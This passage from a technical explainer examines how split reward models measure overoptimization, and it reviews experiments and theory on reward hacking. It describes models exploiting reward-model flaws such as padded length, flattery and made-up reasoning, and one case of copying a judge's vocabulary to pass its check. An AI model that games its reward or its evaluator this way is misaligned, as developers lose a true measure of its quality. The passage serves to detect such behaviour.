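When the held-out model lacks the flaw, the gap is 1.25, half of it selection bias and half exploitation. The row without shared error in the earlier table has the same gap, but all of it is selection bias, so a developer can't tell these cases apart from the size of the gap. The gap can even be negative if the policy's responses happen to suit the held-out model's flaws better than the train model's. When it is negative here, the held-out score is more than twice the true reward, so a developer who took the negative gap as a sign of solid improvement would be wrong.

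Using a different recipe makes the gap harder to interpret, but it can still be a good choice for evaluation. The held-out score is off by $\langle b_2 \rangle$ on average, so a recipe with smaller errors on the policy's responses gives a better estimate.

### Why one held-out model isn't enough

The split-specific error $e_2$ averages to zero over many held-out models, but a developer usually has only one, so the held-out gain includes that model's $\langle e_2 \rangle$. Scoring more responses doesn't remove this term.

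Suppose the optimized policy's answers are 100 words longer than the base policy's. Reward models from the recipe overrate an extra 100 words by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from one model to the next. If the held-out model overrates them by 0.7 points, 0.5 of that is error shared across the recipe and the other 0.2 is specific to this model. Scoring a thousand more prompts would estimate the 0.7 more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

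In symbols, with $N$ prompts and one held-out model, the variance of the held-out gain is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \omega^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the gain from prompt to prompt and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of $\langle e_2 \rangle$ from model to model. Take $\omega = 0.2$ from the length example and let $\tau$ be 1.5. With 1,000 prompts, an error bar based on the variation between prompts would be about 0.05, while the real standard error is 0.21. Using 100,000 prompts lowers the real figure only to 0.20. Averaging five independent held-out models over the original 1,000 prompts lowers it to about 0.10.

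This problem doesn't appear in the running example because the errors there are independent across responses and so average out over many prompts. But a real reward model's errors on similar responses tend to be correlated. Banerjee and colleagues account for this with a Gaussian model in which the estimated gain has variance $d^\top \Sigma d$, where $d$ lists the change in each response's probability and $\Sigma$ contains the covariances between the errors. If errors on different prompts are positively correlated, part of this variance remains however many prompts there are.

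*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning for AI agents. The experimenters combined three independent draws of training data with eight random seeds and evaluated each agent more than once. Repeated evaluation added no measurable variance. The choice of training data accounted for roughly 16 to 22% of the variance in two settings and 48% in the hardest one, and much of the rest was unexplained variation between runs. For reward models too, it is probably more useful to add training runs and data draws than to repeat evaluations.

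Several held-out reward models are harder to get than several thousand prompts. Once the policy has learned from one half of the data, new random halves for evaluation would include comparisons that shaped the policy. The developer can therefore safely split only the unused half, and reward models trained on smaller pieces are noisier.

Another option is to repeat the whole experiment, including the optimization, with new random halves. This estimates the procedure's average gap, not the gap for one particular policy. Random halves from different repetitions share about half of their comparisons, so the spread between repetitions is likely to understate the uncertainty. Swapping the roles of the two reward models is a first step that takes less compute, since it gives a second gap with only one more optimization run.

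### The half-data problem

Developers usually care about a policy optimized against a reward model that uses all of their data, but splitting the data means testing a policy optimized against a weaker reward model. Shah and Li prove that a similar difficulty is unavoidable in their setting, where each candidate has $K$ independent scores and a selector picks the candidate with the highest average over $J$ scores. Without further assumptions about the scores, those $K$ scores can give an unbiased estimate of the selector's performance only if $J$ is smaller than $K$, because a selector that uses all $K$ leaves none for evaluation. One fresh score for the winner solves the problem. For a reward model, this would correspond to collecting new preference data.

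The running example shows how far off the half-data result can be. Suppose its two reward models each used half of the comparisons, and that doubling the data would halve the split-specific variance from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing the shared error. The total variance of the scores falls from 2 to 1.75, and the expected values for the best of 16 become:

| | Half the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
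| Train score | 2.50 | 2.34 |
| True reward | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Selection bias (expected gap) | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Overstatement from shared error | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The gap from the split is almost twice the selection bias in the full-data model. The error that the gap leaves out is slightly larger in the full-data model, because with less noise, selection responds more strongly to everything else in the score, including shared flaws. A developer who applied the half-data result to the full-data model would therefore overestimate selection bias and slightly underestimate exploitation.

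Real reward models may not satisfy the assumptions behind this table. The part of $e$ that comes from chance in training needn't halve when the data double. Shared error can also change with the amount of data. Bastani and colleagues distinguish the error caused by too simple a model, which remains even with unlimited data, from the error caused by regularization, which guards against overfitting by pulling estimates toward zero where data are sparse. More data should reduce the regularization error, so $b$ for the half-data recipe may differ from $b$ for the full-data one.

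More data sometimes leads to worse choices. In one of Shah and Li's examples, two candidates have true values of 0 and 0.5, and each score is off by 1 in a random direction. Choosing by a single score gives an expected true value of 0.375, compared with 0.344 when choosing by the average of two scores.

The held-out score estimates the value of the chosen policy, which can be confused with the value of the best policy available. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) studies choosing an option with one set of samples and valuing it with another. If the samples are unbiased, the estimate is right on average for the chosen option but too low on average for the best option, because the choice sometimes falls on an inferior one. A disappointing held-out score may therefore mean that noise in the train reward model led to a bad choice, and a better policy could still be available.

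### What two reward models can identify

Two reward models from one recipe are enough to measure the size of their split-specific error. When both models score the base policy's responses and the scores are centered within each prompt, subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes true reward and shared error. The variance of the difference is therefore twice the split-specific variance. In the running example, the variance of the difference would be 1, which gives the correct split-specific variance of 0.5. The covariance between the two scores would be 1.5, which is the variance of true reward and shared error combined.

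Kotlarski's lemma, a theorem from 1967, gives a stronger result. It concerns two measurements, $X_1 = M + U_1$ and $X_2 = M + U_2$, with a common part $M$. If $M$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent, $U_1$ averages zero, and a technical condition holds, the joint distribution of the measurements determines the full distribution of each part (*Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models*, 2025). For reward models, $M$ is $r + b$, the sum of true reward and shared error. Even with an unlimited number of scores, we could therefore learn the full distribution of this sum, but not how much of it is true reward.

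The lemma's independence condition is doubtful for reward models. Banerjee and colleagues found that reward models agreed closely on some responses and disagreed widely on others, so the size of $e$ depends on the response. The variance calculation is safer because it needs only uncorrelated errors.

The calculation should also use all of the base policy's responses, not just the best-of-n winners. *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (2026) explains that the classical argument breaks down when the data are selected values, such as the highest of several measurements, because selection makes the errors dependent.

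*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can't separate true reward from shared error. For any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, adding $h$ to the true reward and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with anything calculated from them.

So in the running example, very different situations produce the same data. In each row below, the two reward models' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected train score is 2.50 and the expected held-out score is 1.88.

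| Variance of true reward | Variance of shared error | True reward of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the top row, the held-out score is exactly right. In the bottom row, the base policy's responses don't differ in quality, and best-of-n has selected only for errors that both reward models make. Using more reward models trained with the same recipe would give a better estimate of $r + b$ but wouldn't help distinguish between the rows.

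Evidence from outside the recipe can tell them apart, but only if it's good enough. Afrin and Shihab show that when a stronger judge is used as the gold score, its random noise appears in every reward model's measured error at once, so it looks exactly like shared error. Two gold scores with independent errors would solve this, because their noise drops out of the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. But independence is hard to establish in practice, and even finding two gold scores that broadly agree can be difficult. The two learned judges they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math word problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Where no program can check the answers, the most direct evidence is human labels on the optimized policy's own responses.

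## What have experiments with split reward models found?

*WebGPT* (2021) tested one of the earliest split reward models against human judgments of the policy's own responses. The policy was a language model from OpenAI that answers questions by searching the web. OpenAI trained a "validation" reward model on a separate part of its comparisons and used it to predict how often people would prefer the best of $n$ answers to a single answer. The predictions matched people's choices well for $n$ up to 64. At $n = 64$, people preferred the selected answer 68% of the time, a gain of about 0.75 points under the Bradley–Terry formula.

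The held-out gain includes any shared error, so a good match suggests there was little of it in these answers. But if the people comparing the answers had the same biases as the people who labeled the training data, the match would not reveal those biases. The developers worry that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that labelers find convincing, even when those references don't reflect the evidence fairly.

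The developers also don't claim that the held-out score is reliable for policies trained with reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that most of the comparisons involved answers from best-of-n or from a model imitating human demonstrations, so reinforcement learning could produce answers unlike those either reward model was trained on. Even for best-of-n, they expect the held-out score to become too high once $n$ is large enough, because selection also favors answers that both models score too highly.

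*WebGPT* also gives an efficient way to calculate a held-out score for best-of-n. Draw a large number $N$ of answers once and sort them by train score, from $y_{(1)}$ at the bottom to $y_{(N)}$ at the top. In a random set of $n$ answers, $y_{(i)}$ wins exactly when the other $n-1$ all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. Averaging over all possible sets gives

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, r_2(y_{(i)}),$$

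where $r_2$ is the held-out reward model's score. With $N = 4$ and $n = 2$, the weights from the lowest answer to the highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The estimate is unbiased, and the same $N$ answers work for every $n$ up to $N$.

### The 2022 experiment with reinforcement learning

Four months later, Bai and colleagues published a 50:50 split experiment designed to study the gap itself. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half of the data. In one series, they trained policies of all seven sizes against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of every size then scored every policy, giving 49 evaluations per series.

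The train and held-out scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples and eventually diverged in every case. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become less robust at higher scores, and that larger models are more robust than smaller ones.

In terms of the decomposition, the policies had begun to produce responses with high split-specific error. In the Gaussian best-of-n example, the gap is a quarter of the train gain at every $n$, so the two curves would separate from the start. Here the gap opened late, which suggests that split-specific errors get larger, or easier to find, as the policy moves away from the responses in the preference data. However, a small proportional gap could have been present earlier without being visible on the plot.

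The evidence about reward model size is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that scores rose more steeply with policy size when a larger held-out model did the scoring, and they took this as a sign of robustness. But they describe only centering the scores, not rescaling them, so the steeper rise could also come from the larger model's scores being more spread out. A comparison of the two series seems more informative, because policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter one.

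These runs also limited responses to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, compared with 128 tokens elsewhere in the paper. The policies had little room to raise their scores by writing longer answers, so we can't learn much about that kind of exploitation from this experiment.

The split experiment had no gold score. Bai and colleagues did compare reward-model scores with crowdworkers' preferences, but for policies they trained later. Their paper also describes a likely example of the correlated failures they warn about. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had created the harmlessness data by picking the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good answer to a sensitive question looks like. Both halves of a random split would have the same gap, so a held-out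 reward model would probably have scored these answers highly too.

### Reward models with only 14 coefficients

A network with billions of adjustable parameters can easily fit chance patterns in its data. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested a much less flexible kind of reward model. A language model first rates each response from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as factuality and readability. Response length is the fourteenth feature. A logistic regression then fits a weight for each feature to the preference data, so the data determine only 14 weights.

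Go and colleagues trained two compositional reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, and did the same with a conventional reward model of 3 billion parameters. For each of 100 prompts, they sampled up to 256 responses (up to 16 for the version that used GPT-3.5 to rate the features), picked the one that the first reward model scored highest, and scored it with both. The gap between the two scores was far smaller for the compositional models than for the conventional ones, and swapping the two models' roles didn't change this. The compositional models already agreed with each other when trained on a little over 500 comparisons, while the conventional ones disagreed badly when they had little data.

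The decomposition explains why. Let $f(x,y)$ be the list of 14 feature values and $\lambda_i$ the coefficients fitted to half $i$ of the data, with $\bar\lambda$ their average over many fresh samples. The score is $\lambda_i \cdot f(x,y)$, so

$$e_i(x,y) = (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda) \cdot f(x,y).$$

By a rough calculation, the standard error of a coefficient with 10,000 comparisons is around 0.02, or somewhat more where features overlap. The largest coefficient in the GPT-3.5 version was about 0.25, so the design nearly guarantees that split-specific error is small. The gap between the two reward models won't show errors in the feature values, because the same language model supplies those values to both. If the language model rates confident falsehoods as factual, both reward models will overrate them.

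A small gap therefore shows only that a reward model depends little on the sample of data it was trained on. A reward model that only counted words would have no coefficients to fit, so its gap would always be zero.

Go and colleagues tried something close to this extreme, a model that used only the rating for helpfulness. A single positive coefficient changes the units of the score but not the order of the responses, so two such models would give identical scores after standardization and have no gap. With Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, as the judge, this model's choice from 16 responses beat a random one 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model that used all 14 features and 59% for the conventional reward model. The helpfulness rating turned out to be a good guide, but the gap would also have been zero if it had been a bad one.

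Go and colleagues also ran a gold-score experiment, separate from the split, in which an existing reward model supplied all the labels. They measured whether this model's average score rose with the train score as $n$ increased. The table shows the rank correlations next to Claude's judgments of the best of 16 responses. HH-RLHF, released by Bai and colleagues, contains comparisons of machine-written responses, and SHP contains human-written replies to Reddit posts.

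| Reward model | Correlation with gold score, HH-RLHF | Correlation with gold score, SHP | Preferred by Claude, HH-RLHF | Preferred by Claude, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81% | 67% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74% | 58% |
| Conventional | 0.665 | 0.057 | 59% | 56% |

The conventional reward model comes last in every column, which agrees with the split test. But on SHP, it is barely distinguishable from the Flan-T5 version in Claude's judgments, since each percentage has a standard error of about four points. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the gold-score experiment used artificial labels and stronger selection. A high rank correlation also shows only that the two averages rise together, so the train score could still overstate the improvement several times over.

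### Automatically generated features

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) repeated the split test with features proposed by a language model instead of the hand-written ones. They trained pairs of reward models with 5, 14 or 50 of these features, using separate, equal-sized sets of comparisons for the two models in each pair. On HH-RLHF the two models stayed close, with a limited gap only at higher $n$. On SHP a clear gap appeared at around four responses and persisted. The gap was largest with the hand-written features and smallest with only five proposed features.

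The best of four is mild selection, so the SHP models probably disagreed about ordinary responses already. In the Gaussian setting, if we standardize both models' scores on the base policy's responses, the expected gap is

$$\kappa_n (1 - c),$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. At $n = 4$, a correlation of 0.95 gives a gap of only 0.05 standard deviations, while a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.41. An early gap doesn't require the search to find anything unusual. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that the preferences in SHP vary a lot, which lets models with more features fit noise. It may also matter that people wrote the SHP replies, while a small language model wrote the responses in the test.

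They had no gold score for the split test either, but they did ask GPT-4 Turbo to compare each reward model's choice with a random response. These are the results on SHP, along with held-out preference accuracy:

| Features | Preference accuracy | Preferred by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 67.9% | 55% |

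The gap predicts the judge's preferences better than accuracy does here. The five-feature model has the smallest gap and does well with the judge despite having the lowest accuracy, while the most accurate model does worst. Still, the judge most prefers the model with 14 automatic features. On HH-RLHF, all four models fall between 80% and 83%, so there is little difference for the gap to predict.

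In these comparisons, GPT-4 rated the features and a version of GPT-4 judged the results, so the judge may share some of the reward models' errors. Go and colleagues chose Claude to avoid this. The confidence intervals for the gaps come from resampling prompts, so they leave out variation between pairs of reward models.

### Was the disagreement there before optimization?

The split design predates its use with language models. In 2019, Renz and colleagues used it to study programs that design drug molecules. They trained one classifier on half a dataset to predict whether a molecule would be active against a disease target, then searched for molecules that it scored highly. A classifier trained on the other half gave these molecules much lower scores, and its scores sometimes fell as the search went on. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting biases specific to the first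 classifier.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto questioned this conclusion in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). They set aside 10% of the molecules before training any classifier, then compared the two classifiers' scores on them. The scores already differed by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the molecules with the highest train scores. On one dataset, the top molecules had train scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but held-out scores below 0.2.

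Langevin and colleagues then calculated what held-out scores to expect if optimization had not changed this relationship. For each train score the search reached, they drew held-out scores from ordinary molecules with similar train scores. The optimized molecules' held-out scores didn't fall below the resulting 95% intervals. In the running example, the same calculation would predict a held-out score of three-quarters of the train score, or 1.88 when the train score is 2.50. Only a held-out score below this prediction would need further explanation.

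They also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed well from the start. In one, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half. In the other, they made the classifiers less able to fit noise. Optimization then produced no major gap, but they had also changed where the search began, which may have helped.

Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the reanalysis doesn't rule out exploitation. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules, and so few scored highly that the researchers had to add chemical variants to get smoother estimates. More importantly, the programs still produced poor molecules when the two classifiers agreed. Some had repeated nitrogen rings and long chains with sulfur–sulfur bonds, unlike any realistic drug. Both classifiers scored such molecules highly, so the problem didn't show up as a gap between their scores.

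### How common is the design now?

It's hard to say how many developers use split reward models, since a company can run the test without publishing it. Published examples from 2025 and 2026 seem scarce, and the clearest is by Bravansky and colleagues. Other recent experiments check the train score in different ways.

Some experiments use held-out reward models from other sources. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored policies from several competing training methods with a separate reward model for each objective. The paper's own method still scored highest, while one competing method fell well behind the others. A held-out score may be more reliable for ranking methods than for measuring a single policy's gain, because errors the held-out model shares with the training reward model cancel out if all the methods exploit them equally.

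In image generation, researchers can choose among many existing reward models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some that score visual appeal or human preference, such as HPS and PickScore, and others that score how well an image matches its prompt, such as VQAScore. If researchers use one of these models to check another, part of the gap between the two scores may reflect the different qualities they measure rather than reward hacking.

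*DiT-Reward* (2026) did nearly the reverse of a split experiment. It trained a reward model on the same mix of preference data as an existing one, but built it on an image-generating network instead of a vision-language model. Reward hacking began at a similar stage with both, but the policies trained against them had different biases. A split experiment that uses the same training recipe for all its reward models would miss biases of this kind.

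Another approach replaces the second reward model with a benchmark. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies for mental health counseling and for story writing, and scored each on an outside benchmark for its task. It treats a falling benchmark score alongside a rising train score as the sign of hacking. This test can catch errors that two split reward models would share, provided the benchmark doesn't share them too. But it doesn't detect hacking while both scores are rising, as they would in the running example, where half of the train gain is false. For reasoning problems with checkable answers, accuracy can serve as the benchmark score, as it did in the math experiments by Yu and colleagues.

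These designs are easy to confuse because their plots look similar. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reprints a plot from Gao and colleagues and describes the gap between its curves as the degree of overoptimization, measured with a "held-out reference reward model". That reference model supplied the gold score, so the gap included all of the train model's error, both selection bias and exploitation. A gap between split reward models would leave out the error that the two models share.

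## When does a gap show exploitation and not just selection bias?

Chance errors alone can cause a gap between two split reward models, and Langevin and colleagues found that the gap may exist before optimization begins. A developer who sees a gap therefore needs more evidence before concluding that the policy is exploiting the train reward model. The most useful evidence is whether the held-out score keeps rising as optimization continues. The base policy's responses also help, because they show what held-out score to expect from selection alone.

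### Three findings with one name

Researchers use "reward hacking" for three findings: a score that overstates the improvement, a fall in true reward while the score still rises (overoptimization), and exploitation of a reward model's systematic flaws. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists needless length, excessive agreement with the user and made-up reasoning as examples of exploitation.

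Overstatement, exploitation and a fall in true reward don't always occur together. The running Gaussian example shows only overstatement, because half of the train gain is false but true reward rises with every extra draw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes exploitation without a measured decline. A change to a language model's instructions led it to copy an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects stayed the same. True reward can also fall without any identifiable flaw, as in the earlier example where the scores of five bad responses were much noisier than those of five good ones.

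The size of a reward model's errors doesn't settle whether a gap comes from exploitation or selection bias, and some errors even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified form of policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. In this setting, if a mediocre response is common and the best response is rare, accurate rewards can leave the policy stuck on the mediocre one for a very long time. A reward model that underrates the mediocre response can speed up improvement.

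### Why direction matters more than size

Wahi gives a small example in which we can calculate everything exactly. The base policy has five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Train score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 |

The train scores are nearly right for a, b and c, which make up 96% of the base policy's outputs. They are far too high for d and e. Best-of-n returns a given output when no candidate scores higher and at least one candidate is that output. If $F_i$ is the total base probability of output $i$ and everything scoring below it, this has probability $F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n$. Averaging over the outputs gives:

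| $n$ | Train score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With a few draws, d and e rarely appear, and best-of-n mostly picks b or c. With thousands of draws, almost every set of candidates contains an e, and best-of-n picks it.

At $n = 16$, true reward is already falling, and the score overstates the improvement by 0.70 standard deviations of true reward. In the running Gaussian example, the overstatement at $n = 16$ is larger, at 1.25 standard deviations, but true reward is still rising, so a developer who looked only at the size of the overstatement would worry about the wrong policy.

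The direction of the held-out curve is also easier to measure than the size of the gap, which depends on each reward model's zero point and unit. Adding a constant to the held-out scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, can't turn a rising curve into a falling one.

The Gaussian model allows only one direction. When the train and held-out scores are jointly normal, the average held-out score is a straight-line function of the train score, so the held-out curve can't rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the Gaussian case to errors that are correlated with true reward. If true reward has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, each extra point of score brings, on average,

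$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

points of true reward. This is positive whenever true reward varies more than the error does. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be high where true reward is low. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ it is −0.25, but true reward then falls from the start. A rise followed by a fall needs something other than normal errors.

A held-out curve can fall even when true reward doesn't. The expected held-out gain is the sum of true reward and shared error, and either could be falling. Suppose a policy first learns to write long answers, which both reward models overrate, and later switches to a style that only the train model overrates. The held-out score may fall at the switch even if the answers are no worse. A rising curve doesn't prove improvement either. If the held-out model in Wahi's example also gave d and e the highest scores, its curve would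 rise up to $n = 4{,}096$.

### The 2022 scaling laws

The best-known curves of this kind come from the experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT to compute the gold score and to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized policies against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

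With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ and the base policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to the base level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25, at a KL distance of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, though the gold score formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

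Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the fit was partly a prediction. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data did not improve it. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance and the gap between its train and gold scores was almost the same.

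They also interpreted the coefficients. The train score rose roughly in proportion to $d$. If the only problem were independent noise, the gold score would also rise in proportion to $d$, but less steeply. They therefore attributed the difference between the train score's slope and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, the category that includes the winner's curse. They attributed $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, as optimization reached responses unlike those in the training data.

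This reading is better supported for the decline in gold score than for the difference in slopes. The kind of noise Gao and colleagues assume can't make the gold score fall, so something else must explain the decline. But the difference in slopes may reflect exploitation as well as noise. Gao and colleagues point out that longer answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that learned to favor length would then give padded answers higher scores. This exploitation would appear in the slope and look much like regressional Goodhart.

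### What later work changed

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, moved from artificial labels to 14 existing reward models and used the accuracy of answers to math problems as the true reward. They summarized each reward model's behavior under best-of-n in one number,

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

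where $f$ is the fitted curve for true reward, $g$ is the curve for the train score and $k$ is the largest amount of optimization tested. Reward models with a lower $\gamma$ tended to produce better policies, and the relationship held for PPO as well as best-of-n, with an $r^2$ above 0.7.

Kim and colleagues used $\gamma$ to judge benchmarks for reward models. One design compared human-written solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, and its results explained only about 3% of the variation in $\gamma$ between reward models. Designs that compared several right answers with several wrong ones, all from a variety of language models, explained up to 94%. However, the benchmarks that best predicted $\gamma$ weren't those that best predicted PPO results, so the team advises treating $\gamma$ as a tool and not as the goal.

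They call $\gamma$ the "degree of overoptimization", but it measures only the size of the gap, not its direction. If the train score is $g(x) = 2x$ and true reward is $f(x) = x$, true reward never falls and $\gamma$ is 1. If the train score is $g(x) = x$ and true reward is $f(x) = x(1 - 0.75x/k)$, $\gamma$ is also 1, but true reward peaks at $x = 2k/3$ and loses a quarter of its peak value by $x = k$. A developer would want to stop early only in the second case.

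Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a simple formula for the effect of data, which the 2022 experiment hadn't. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added less than the one before. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model. In their theory, optimizing past a KL distance of about $\log M$ brings no further benefit, so doubling the comparisons justifies at most about doubling $n$.

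The same rise and fall has also appeared with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions against written grading criteria. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell while its train score climbed to 72%.

### Can random error alone make true reward fall?

Whether a gap shows exploitation and not just selection bias depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true reward plus an independent error and keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows; the normal distribution is light-tailed. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the kept responses grows without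 limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, it eventually returns to the base policy's level.

When true reward and error are both normally distributed, an extreme score is more likely to come from two fairly large values than from one enormous value. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a true reward of 5 and an error of 5 than from a true reward of 0 and an error of 10. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from a single enormous error, and the response is probably no better than average.

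A simple example shows the effect on best-of-n. Let true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly and adds 100 points to the other 1%, chosen at random. The best of 16 responses has an average true reward of 1.51, because usually none of the 16 has the extra points. At $n = 200$ the average drops to 0.83, because a few candidates usually have the extra points and best-of-n chooses only among those. At $n = 1{,}000$ about ten candidates have them, and choosing the best of ten brings the average back to about 1.5. With heavy-tailed errors, the average does not recover in the limit, because larger samples keep including larger errors.

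So a falling curve doesn't prove that the reward model has a systematic flaw, but a curve that falls below the base level is stronger evidence of one. If errors are independent of true reward, a better response always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one, however the errors are distributed, so best-of-n can't lower average true reward below the base policy's. The same argument applies to the held-out score if the train model's split-specific error is independent of everything the two models have in common. In Wahi's example, true reward starts at 0.31 and ends at 0.10, which independent errors couldn't have produced.

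The reason light-tailed independent errors do no harm is even simpler for the policy that exactly maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. This policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty. If the score is $T + E$, this factor splits into $e^{T/\beta} e^{E/\beta}$. When $T$ and $E$ are independent, $e^{E/\beta}$ doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. The policy therefore has the same average true reward as one trained with a perfect reward model and the same penalty, although it is farther from the base policy.

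The penalty offers much less protection when the tails are heavy. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance. These policies slightly raise the probability of responses with enormous scores, which barely increases the KL distance. Best-of-n is less vulnerable to this extreme case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the expected best-of-n score grows no faster than a power of $\log n$.

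Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found that their scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for text that would score extremely highly under one of them. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would move more than 13 units of KL distance from the base policy and gain less than 0.03 points. They therefore suspect that the decline in the 2022 experiment came from errors that depend on true reward, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

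Errors that depend on true reward can do damage even when they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. In one of their examples, true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true reward between −1 and 1, and the reward model scores all other responses perfectly. This reward model is more accurate than one with the same noise everywhere. Yet as the threshold rises, average true reward goes back to zero, because only mediocre responses can get the very largest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a worse case, in which true reward averages 1 and can't be negative, and low-quality responses tend to get the largest errors. Average true reward then falls to zero, the lowest possible value.

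### A test using the base policy's responses

If optimization only favored responses with high train scores, what held-out score should we expect? The following test, which is our own construction, compares that prediction with the actual result:

1. For each prompt $x$, draw many responses from the base policy and score them with both reward models.
2. Estimate the average held-out score at each train score, $m_x(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r_2(x,y) \mid r_1(x,y) = s]$.
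3. Score the optimized policy's responses to the same prompts with the train model, look up $m_x$ at each of those scores and average the results. This is the predicted held-out score.
4. Compare the prediction with the held-out score that the policy actually gets.

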